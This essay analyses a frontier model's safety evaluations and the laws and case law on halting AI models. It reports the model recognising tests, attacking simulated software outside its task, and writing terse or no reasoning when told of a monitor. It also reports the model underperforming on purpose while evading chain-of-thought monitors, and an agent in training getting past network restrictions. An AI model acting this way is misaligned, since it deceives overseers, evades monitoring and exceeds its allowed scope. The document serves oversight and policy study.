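OpenAI had to guard against the danger that criminals might use Astra for attacks and the danger that the model might attack someone without being asked. The evidence on misuse was fairly good. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and four outside teams failed to find a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The evidence that Astra would not attack anyone unprompted was much harder to interpret, because the model could often detect that it was being tested.

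### What the outside testers could conclude

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a nearly final version of Astra for three days. On two of those days it could read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100.

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether it was aligned or misaligned, because the testing period was short and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. It did so in 41.1 percent of samples at the second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 percent at the highest setting.

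The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found worrying behaviour when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), the model attacked simulated software projects outside the exercise. It did so in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

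AISI published its own report on 28 September. With OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI had reported the opposite trend before the release. In its own test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into planted targets outside its task 55.4 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Both results can be right because the tests used different situations, so a perfect score in one situation shows little about others.

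Evaluation awareness also makes a bad result harder to interpret. Astra frequently considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to believe nothing was real, AISI's result would be much weaker evidence of danger. The result would still be some cause for concern because, as AISI noted, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they attacked real systems.

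AISI also found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being told to. But its tests covered only a narrow range of misbehaviour, and it did not have time to finish testing how well the model could evade monitoring.

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to make these limits clearer. It added that the lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness. The evidence had not changed, but customers who read the original summary had seen it described more confidently.

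### Whether testers could tell if Astra was safe

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, claimed in a podcast that the testers "told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe" and that OpenAI released it anyway.

According to the system card, none of the testers judged whether Astra as a whole was safe enough to release. Only Apollo said that the results of its own tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. AISI reported specific misbehaviour and declined to make any claim about how well monitors could oversee the model overall. Irregular tested hacking ability, and SecureBio tested biological knowledge and safeguards.

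The claim that Astra recognised tests "around half the time" is accurate for Apollo's tests at the highest effort setting. In a more realistic simulation, which OpenAI built from its employees' past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When another model had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

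A weaker version of the criticism still holds. No outside tester found strong evidence that Astra would behave well when it believed the stakes were real, and OpenAI released it without such evidence.

### How much a clean test is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model is dangerous. It runs a test that a safe model always passes. A dangerous model recognises the test half the time and behaves well, and otherwise fails. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is:

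> (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 11%

A clean result on this test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous by less than half, whereas a clean result on a test that no model could recognise would have lowered it to zero. If missing a danger is nine times as bad as pausing unnecessarily, the developer should pause whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent. It is still above 10 percent after a clean result, so the developer should still pause.

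A second test helps if the model's chance of recognising it doesn't depend on whether it recognised the first. Passing both would then lower the probability that the model is dangerous to about 6 percent. But if the same clue reveals both tests, a dangerous model that passes one will pass the other, and the probability stays at 11 percent.

The calculation doesn't translate directly into a probability for Astra, because Apollo measured how often the model mentioned being tested across many runs. If a dangerous model detected the test in a random half of its runs and misbehaved in all the others, testers would almost certainly see it misbehave within ten runs. A result like Apollo's is still worrying because the dangerous behaviour may be rare or may appear only in situations the model treats as real.

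The measured rate may also be too low, because it counts only the runs in which Astra wrote down its suspicion. If a dangerous model always recognised the test but mentioned it only half the time, a clean result would leave the probability at 20 percent. OpenAI tried to account for test awareness by excluding the simulated coding tasks in which Astra or its predecessor mentioned a test. In the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious lapses. That is useful evidence if a model that did not mention a test suspected nothing, but Astra had become better at controlling what it wrote.

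### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

AISI asked Astra to follow arbitrary rules about how it wrote its reasoning. Astra complied in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. AISI measured difficulty by how long the problems take a person, and the figure rose from 3.6 minutes to 30.9, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

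In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target. When OpenAI also mentioned that a monitor was reading the chain of thought, Astra wrote a much shorter one, and some attacks at the highest effort settings contained no written reasoning. OpenAI had not asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that also saw the model's actions still caught every attack.

Deliberate failure on a test is harder to catch, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model meant to give it. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of cases, down from nearly all with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch Astra reliably if the model tried to underperform secretly.

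This weakens any finding that a model falls below a capability threshold. OpenAI did not place Astra at the Critical level in biology, partly because the model scored below the cutoffs on all four current tests for that level. There is no sign that Astra deliberately underperformed on them, and OpenAI saw these abilities mainly when it instructed the model to use them. But under a rule-out standard, the company needs a reason to believe low scores, and it is now harder to give one.

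OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not published the limit, so outsiders cannot tell when the promise would require it to stop.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues for release largely by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in use. In the simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for a serious lapse 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Astra also did better on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. The release might therefore make customers safer if they switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

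This argument is based on how often a model misbehaves and leaves out how much harm each lapse can do. Astra had 34 lapses to its predecessor's 73, so its expected harm per task is higher if each lapse does more than about 2.1 times as much damage. That is plausible for a model whose hacking ability had just risen from High to Critical. However, most of the flagged lapses were ordinary overreach, such as using a password without permission, and OpenAI classed none of them as part of a broader misaligned plan.

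OpenAI also argued that monitoring would contain misaligned behavior that training had missed. It had extended its internal misalignment monitoring to a publicly released model for the first time. The monitors read Astra's reasoning and actions as it works and can stop a task, but they do not approve each step beforehand, so some harm could occur before they intervene. The company said that the safeguards on its public models in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened in an internal test with fewer safeguards. If so, Astra may have been more dangerous inside the company than outside it, and cancelling the release would not have removed the internal danger.

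These are reasonable arguments, but OpenAI applied different standards of evidence to ability and behaviour. It restricted work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, but it accepted evidence that Astra behaved better than the previous model, without requiring itself to rule out that Astra would misuse that ability. If it had required this, it probably could not have released Astra, or perhaps any later model, until someone invented better tests.

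### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

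The escape did less damage than the July attack, yet the halt that followed seems to have been broader. That makes sense if OpenAI took the escape as evidence that its repairs were inadequate. It had spent two months hardening its research environments and had restarted its largest run only after meeting its new requirements. When an agent escaped anyway, the company had reason to doubt every other job that relied on similar protection.

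According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. The test is therefore OpenAI's own confidence, and OpenAI had also been confident on 28 August. No report had confirmed by early October that the September halt had ended, and an outsider could not easily tell a continuing halt from a quiet restart. Astra stayed on the market despite the halt, and on 29 September OpenAI added a new product to the system card, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra.

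OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The original Astra, which OpenAI did release, had also gone outside its authorised scope in AISI's simulations. GPT-6.1 may have behaved worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the September incident. OpenAI has not published the test results or a threshold for release, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right or what the model would have to do to qualify.

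### Requiring a safety case before training continues

In September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and industries where failures can kill people have long relied on them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* had already argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

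The proposal would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would need a safety case to continue training. In July, OpenAI kept training until an attack prompted it to stop. A developer would also have to state its assumptions, such as that its monitors would catch an escape, and reviewers could question them before an incident proved them wrong.

A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a disaster, that its controls would prevent one, or that the model would not try. Once OpenAI had designated Astra Critical, it could no longer argue that the model was unable to cause a disaster by hacking. The argument that a model would not try is weaker when the model can recognise tests. The argument from controls is the strongest of the three, because monitors with access to both reasoning and actions caught nearly all the sabotage in several tests. But it depends on containment,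 which failed in July and again in September.

A safety case for training is harder to make than one for release because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to predict its behaviour from smaller or earlier models, and the prediction may fail. Astra's ability to control its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in the same way with previous models, and OpenAI is still investigating why. A safety case written at the start of training could have been out of date by the end. The developer would need to renew the case at intervals and stop training if it could not.

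The main objection is that a safety-case requirement changes little if the developer judges its own case. OpenAI's hold on its largest run already resembled such a requirement, since the company wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding, but OpenAI itself then decided that it could proceed. 80,000 Hours similarly objects that each company chooses its own thresholds, judges its own models and can change the rules.

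A written case would still be useful if OpenAI published it. Outsiders know that Apollo considered its own results inconclusive only because OpenAI said so in the system card. But outsiders can't stop a training run, so a published weakness matters only if someone who can stop the run acts on it.

Dario Amodei's proposal of 12 September would give independent judgment a larger role. He suggested checkpoints that a model could pass only if its alignment was certified as appropriate to its abilities. As a first step, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to The Indian Express, these evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. They could show that a safety case was wrong, but the company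 could continue training unless the evaluators also had the power to stop it.

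## What a regulator must show before it can stop a model

Few laws give public officials the power to stop a model. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a developer withdraw a dangerous model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure and fines instead. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models but repealed it before it took effect.

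### From suspicion to recall in the European Union

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A recall would normally come about in four steps:

1. A scientific panel sends a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", and it must describe the facts behind its suspicion.
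2. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission demands documents from the developer and evaluates the model, either itself or through experts it appoints. It may do this without an alert.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission requests that the developer reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model.
4. If the developer refuses, the Commission may fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power since 2 August 2026.

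"Reason to suspect" is close to the credible indications standard, which is appropriate because an alert only starts an inquiry. But the voting rule, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, is stricter than this wording because it requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to agree. The European Commission recruited 60 experts, so if all of them are serving, an alert needs 31 votes. If 20 biologists saw a danger that the other 40 members felt unable to judge, the panel would send no alert, although most people would say there was reason to suspect a danger.

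The evidence needed for a recall is unclear. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The next item, on withdrawing or recalling the model, doesn't repeat this test. Only the article's opening words, "where necessary and appropriate", clearly apply to it. On a literal reading, the Commission would need less evidence to remove a model than to ask for a better filter. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate and a recall is much more burdensome than a filter. The Commission would be wise to complete an evaluation and meet the stricter test before it requests a recall.

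The Act doesn't define "serious and substantiated concern". "Substantiated" suggests that the Commission needs evidence specific to the model, while "concern" suggests that it doesn't have to show that harm is more likely than not. Either way, the Commission bears the burden of proof.

The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. For example, the developer could offer to pause until a stated condition is met, and the Commission could make that pause a legal duty.

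Developers also have a right to be heard. A recital in the AI Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives them the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety. Under that regulation, authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, compared with the 90 minutes the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026. In an emergency, EU authorities may act before hearing from the company.

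A recall under Article 93 removes a model from the European market. The article does not mention halting the model's training or its use inside the company, and people outside Europe could still use it. If the danger is that someone will build a weapon with the model's help, a European recall may prevent only a small part of the harm. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual turnover, or about eleven days' worth, so a developer might rather pay it than withdraw its main product for months. The Commission could presumably fine the developer again if it kept refusing.

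### Who judges the risk under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice covers more of a developer's work. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act. Under Measure 4.2, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". They must also act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

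This comes close to the rule-out standard, since work stops unless the developer finds the risk acceptable. The developer defines which capability levels matter, decides how much risk it will accept at each, and judges whether its model is within the limit. The Code restricts this judgment mainly by requiring a safety margin, which must allow for tests that understate a model's abilities and for safeguards that attackers bypass.

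The developer must send the AI Office a report that justifies in detail its decision to proceed and gives the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But the report isn't due until the developer releases the model. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days later, after a shorter interim one. Officials can therefore challenge the developer's reasons, but the developer doesn't need their approval before release. If they disagree with its judgment, they have to use Article 93.

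### "Unreasonable risk" in California

California's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, began with something close to a rule-out standard. According to the law firm Benesch, an early version required enough testing to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability. The version the legislature passed in August 2024 instead prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

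A risk can be unreasonable even if disaster is unlikely. In a 1947 negligence case, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are at fault if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Applied to a pause, this gives a probability threshold of C / L, or about 11 percent if a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false pause. Courts seldom put numbers into Hand's formula, and the attorney general would still have had to persuade a judge that the risk was more likely than not unreasonable. But that is much easier than proving that the model would probably cause a disaster.

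Under California's SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to order a halt. A campaign page for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said the state could act before anyone was hurt if a developer's negligence posed an imminent threat to public safety. Evidence might have come from employees, since the bill would have protected those who reported an unreasonable risk to the attorney general. The law firm Foley & Lardner found it unclear how the ban would affect models that companies used only in-house.

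Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than their use, so it could miss a small but dangerous model and give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. These objections are stronger against the bill's scope than against its test, because an attorney general would have needed evidence about a particular model to win in court.

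### New York's ban and its removal

New York's legislature adopted the same test in 2025. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Deploy" included a developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and testing. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, so a judge would have decided whether to halt the model.

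Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Such vagueness is a problem for a company that must decide before a launch whether a judge would later call the risk unreasonable. Lawmakers could have defined a threshold or listed the tests a developer had to run, but they removed the ban instead. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the ban is absent from the amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to seek an injunction under the act.

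Cooley also reports that the original act required annual independent audits, but the text the legislature passed in 2025 does not require them. Illinois's SB 315 does provide for audits. An audit can show that a company has broken its own rules, but someone else still needs the authority to stop the model.

The amended New York act contains one ban on operating a model. Under the final text from the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current statement of its owners and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's expenses. The fine for a missing statement is $1,000 a day, after a hearing. The act does not stop a developer that has met both conditions from releasing a model, however dangerous the model is.

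### Making companies keep their own promises

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer promises a pause in its framework, ignoring that promise breaks the law. This gives the company policies of 2023–2026 some legal force, but the penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

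A company can also change its promise. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but neither law requires a regulator to accept the justification. Anthropic gave its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, so such a rule would not have prevented the change. Fining companies for breaking their frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague frameworks. NVIDIA's promise to halt development "when necessary", for example, would be very hard to enforce.

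New York's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter than some company policies about dangers that competitors' models also pose. It excludes danger from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't disregard a danger because a rival has released a model that gives the same help, though Meta's "uniquely enable" condition may allow this.

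Both states also reduced the evidence that officials will receive about near misses. The first version of New York's law covered a model acting on its own in a way that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". In the final version, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would have fitted the first definition more easily. The California State Assembly says that changes to SB 53 similarly limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm, and also cut the maximum fine from $10 million.

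| Law or code | What would justify a halt | Who could order or request it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Necessary and appropriate"; probably also "serious and substantiated concern" | The Commission requests it and can fine a developer that refuses |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk not "determined to be acceptable" | The developer |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | A court, at the attorney general's request |
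| SB 53 | No test for a halt | Nobody under this law; the attorney general can seek fines |
| RAISE, as first passed | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| RAISE, as amended | No safety test for a halt | Nobody under this law; the attorney general can seek fines |

### The White House Accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might persuade a board to halt a model, but the accord gives no official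 the power to order a halt.

Congress could override the state laws or replace them with something stronger. Cooley reports that by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Pre-empting them without replacing them would weaken oversight, but it would remove little power to stop a model, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act give officials no such power.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would prohibit developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The ban would apply to any developer that refused testing, even if no one had found a danger, but not automatically to one whose model did badly on the tests. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before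 the next Congress takes office on 3 January 2027.

### How courts have treated precaution

If a legislature gave an agency the power to halt models, developers would challenge its decisions in court. Three older cases, on petrol, industrial chemicals and animal feed, show what judges might demand.

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Scientists knew that lead was poisonous, but they could not show how much harm came from car exhaust as opposed to food, paint and other sources. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate fuels whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority held that the agency could show danger without proving actual harm, and that under a precautionary law the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step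 proof of cause and effect". It treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a very great harm could be enough. Americans' average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead in petrol. This was much better evidence than the EPA had in 1973, and it became available partly because the agency had acted.

Four years later the Supreme Court was more demanding in the Benzene case, Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, and the agency assumed that no level was safe. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, concluded that the agency first had to show that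 exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a "significant risk". He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly be insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. He did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions if reputable science supported them.

The Benzene test combines two probabilities, the chance that a risk exists and the size of that risk, which can produce odd results. Suppose an agency is 60 percent sure that a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and otherwise thinks it harmless. The overall chance of disaster is 0.06 percent, but the agency could meet the test because a significant risk is more likely than not. Now suppose the agency is 40 percent sure that a model carries a 50 percent chance of disaster, and otherwise thinks it harmless.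 The overall chance is 20 percent, yet the agency could fail the test. The agency should therefore state the overall chance as its finding, and argue that a 20 percent chance of disaster is itself a significant risk.

The European case, Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU withdrew the drug's authorisation in case bacteria became resistant to it and passed the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. The Court of First Instance upheld the ban, although the EU's own scientific committee had not found that the evidence justified one. It ruled that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, or on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified", but need not wait until research has fully demonstrated the danger. They must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment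 as the circumstances allow. If they reject their experts' conclusion, they must give reasons of comparable scientific weight.

Suppose an agency had tried to recall Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because people in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial wrote better plans with the model's help.

Under *Ethyl*, the agency could have argued that even a modest chance of a biological attack endangers the public, if its statute contained a word such as "endanger". The Benzene case would have required more. A score on a written plan does not measure the probability of harm, so the agency would have had to estimate how many people would try to make a weapon, how many would succeed with the model's help, and how many would have succeeded without it. Under *Pfizer*, a controlled trial would probably have counted as more than conjecture, but the agency would have had to explain why it needed a recall when Anthropic's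 filters might have been enough.

Evaluation awareness creates a further problem for the agency. If GPT-6 Astra behaves well in tests it may have recognised as tests, the agency can say that nobody has shown the model to be safe. That would justify a halt under the rule-out standard, but it is not evidence of a significant risk, and a court might call it conjecture under *Pfizer*. To halt a model on that basis, an agency would probably need a statute that puts the burden of proof on the developer.

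The American cases are also an uncertain guide to how a court would rule now. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. An agency that relied on a general word like "endanger" to halt a leading AI model might lose in court, however strong its evidence. The June 2026 order against Anthropic faced a different kind of scrutiny, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual review.

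### Whether officials should have the power

The main argument for letting a regulator stop a model is that the regulator doesn't lose revenue when a launch is late, so it can apply the public's threshold for a pause instead of the developer's. It can also apply that threshold to every developer in the market, so a careful company is less likely to fall behind a careless one.

A regulator that wants to avoid blame may stop too many safe models. People may blame it for a disaster it could have prevented, while few will notice the medical research that a halted model would have assisted. Requiring the regulator to publish its estimate of the losses a halt would cause could reduce this bias, although such estimates are easy to dispute.

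Limited expertise is a more immediate problem. On finishing their work in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to increase the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They wrote that its existing staff were excellent but few, and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They admired the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited leading researchers by paying unusually well for a government body, but which had no regulation to enforce. A regulator with too few experts has to rely on the developer's own tests, so its judgment is not very independent. Better funding could fix this, but it would not remove a developer's interest in launching its own model.

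Officials can also misuse the power for political ends, as critics suspected in the case of Fable 5. A written standard, published reasons and a hearing make misuse harder, and the EU procedure provides for reasons and a hearing. These safeguards don't protect against a regulator that refuses to act because its government wants to please the industry or avoid a trade dispute. A company's promise to pause would still be useful then, because it doesn't depend on an official being willing to enforce it.

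An appeal may be decided too late to correct a mistake. Pfizer waited more than three years for its judgment, and the ban stayed in force throughout. A leading AI model may be obsolete within a year, so a developer that won after such a wait would gain little. If the court instead suspended the halt, the public would be exposed to the model until the case ended.

In urgent civil cases, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. A party that wants a longer halt before trial must usually show at a hearing that it is likely to win. Under similar rules, an agency could halt a model for two weeks on credible signs of danger, but would then have to persuade a judge to continue the halt. Two weeks may be too short to test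 a model that can recognise tests, so the legislature would also have to decide what happens if the evidence is still inconclusive when the order expires.

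## The capability limits and waiting periods proposed in November 2026

A regulator with two weeks to test a model may learn little if the model can recognise the tests. In November 2026 leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published three proposals under which a halt could begin before anyone had found a sign of danger:

- On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers stop at an agreed score for how well a model predicts text.
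- On 30 November Dario Amodei called for a law that would let an agency block training, and would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor.
- Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed tiers of capability that a developer could enter only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

### How perplexity works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text and code. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is when it does this with material it has not seen before. The score depends on the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Developers usually quote its logarithm, which is an average over all n tokens:

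> log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a line of code probabilities of 50, 25, 80 and 40 percent. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and their average is 0.80. The perplexity is e raised to that average, and both fall as predictions improve. Here it is about 2.2, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

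Pachocki published OpenAI's scores in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measures them on a fixed snapshot of its own code kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that appeared, or that Pachocki expects |
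|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| A recent model given open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further major abilities, not yet known |

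Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to the model that scored 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

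### A trigger that needs no evidence of danger

Pachocki wants developers to commit to not crossing a shared limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. They would agree on a concrete milestone for that improvement. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, which had become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra.

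Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a company's next model would score 0.69. The company must stop, even if its existing models have passed every safety test and nobody can name anything dangerous that the new one would do. Nobody has to estimate at that point how likely the danger is. Evidence that the new model is safe wouldn't end the halt, because the condition for resuming is about monitoring tools.

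Pachocki favors such a trigger because he doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. Work would therefore continue under the credible indications standard. He also expects models to become more aware of tests, which would make clean results less reassuring.

The companies would still have to judge the danger when they chose the number. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false pause, they should set the limit where they think the next model would have more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Past scores help little with that estimate. Pachocki concedes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and welcomes the measure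 as one of several.

The halt could also last for years, because it would end only when researchers reached the milestone. Stopping on weak evidence is easiest to justify when the stop is short, so developers who agreed to this halt would need to be fairly sure that models beyond the limit were dangerous, or that the monitoring problem was close to being solved.

Perplexity has practical advantages as a trigger. Developers can usually forecast a large training run's score from smaller runs, so they could stop before building the model. Perplexity also stays useful for longer than most benchmarks, which models outgrow within a few years, and OpenAI has used this kind of measurement throughout. A limit on computing power would be just as easy to check, but a developer could stay under it and build a stronger model with more efficient methods. For this reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus,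 speaking personally, prefers perplexity, but is not sure it is the right measure.

### What the score misses

Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses as a measure. Developers use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

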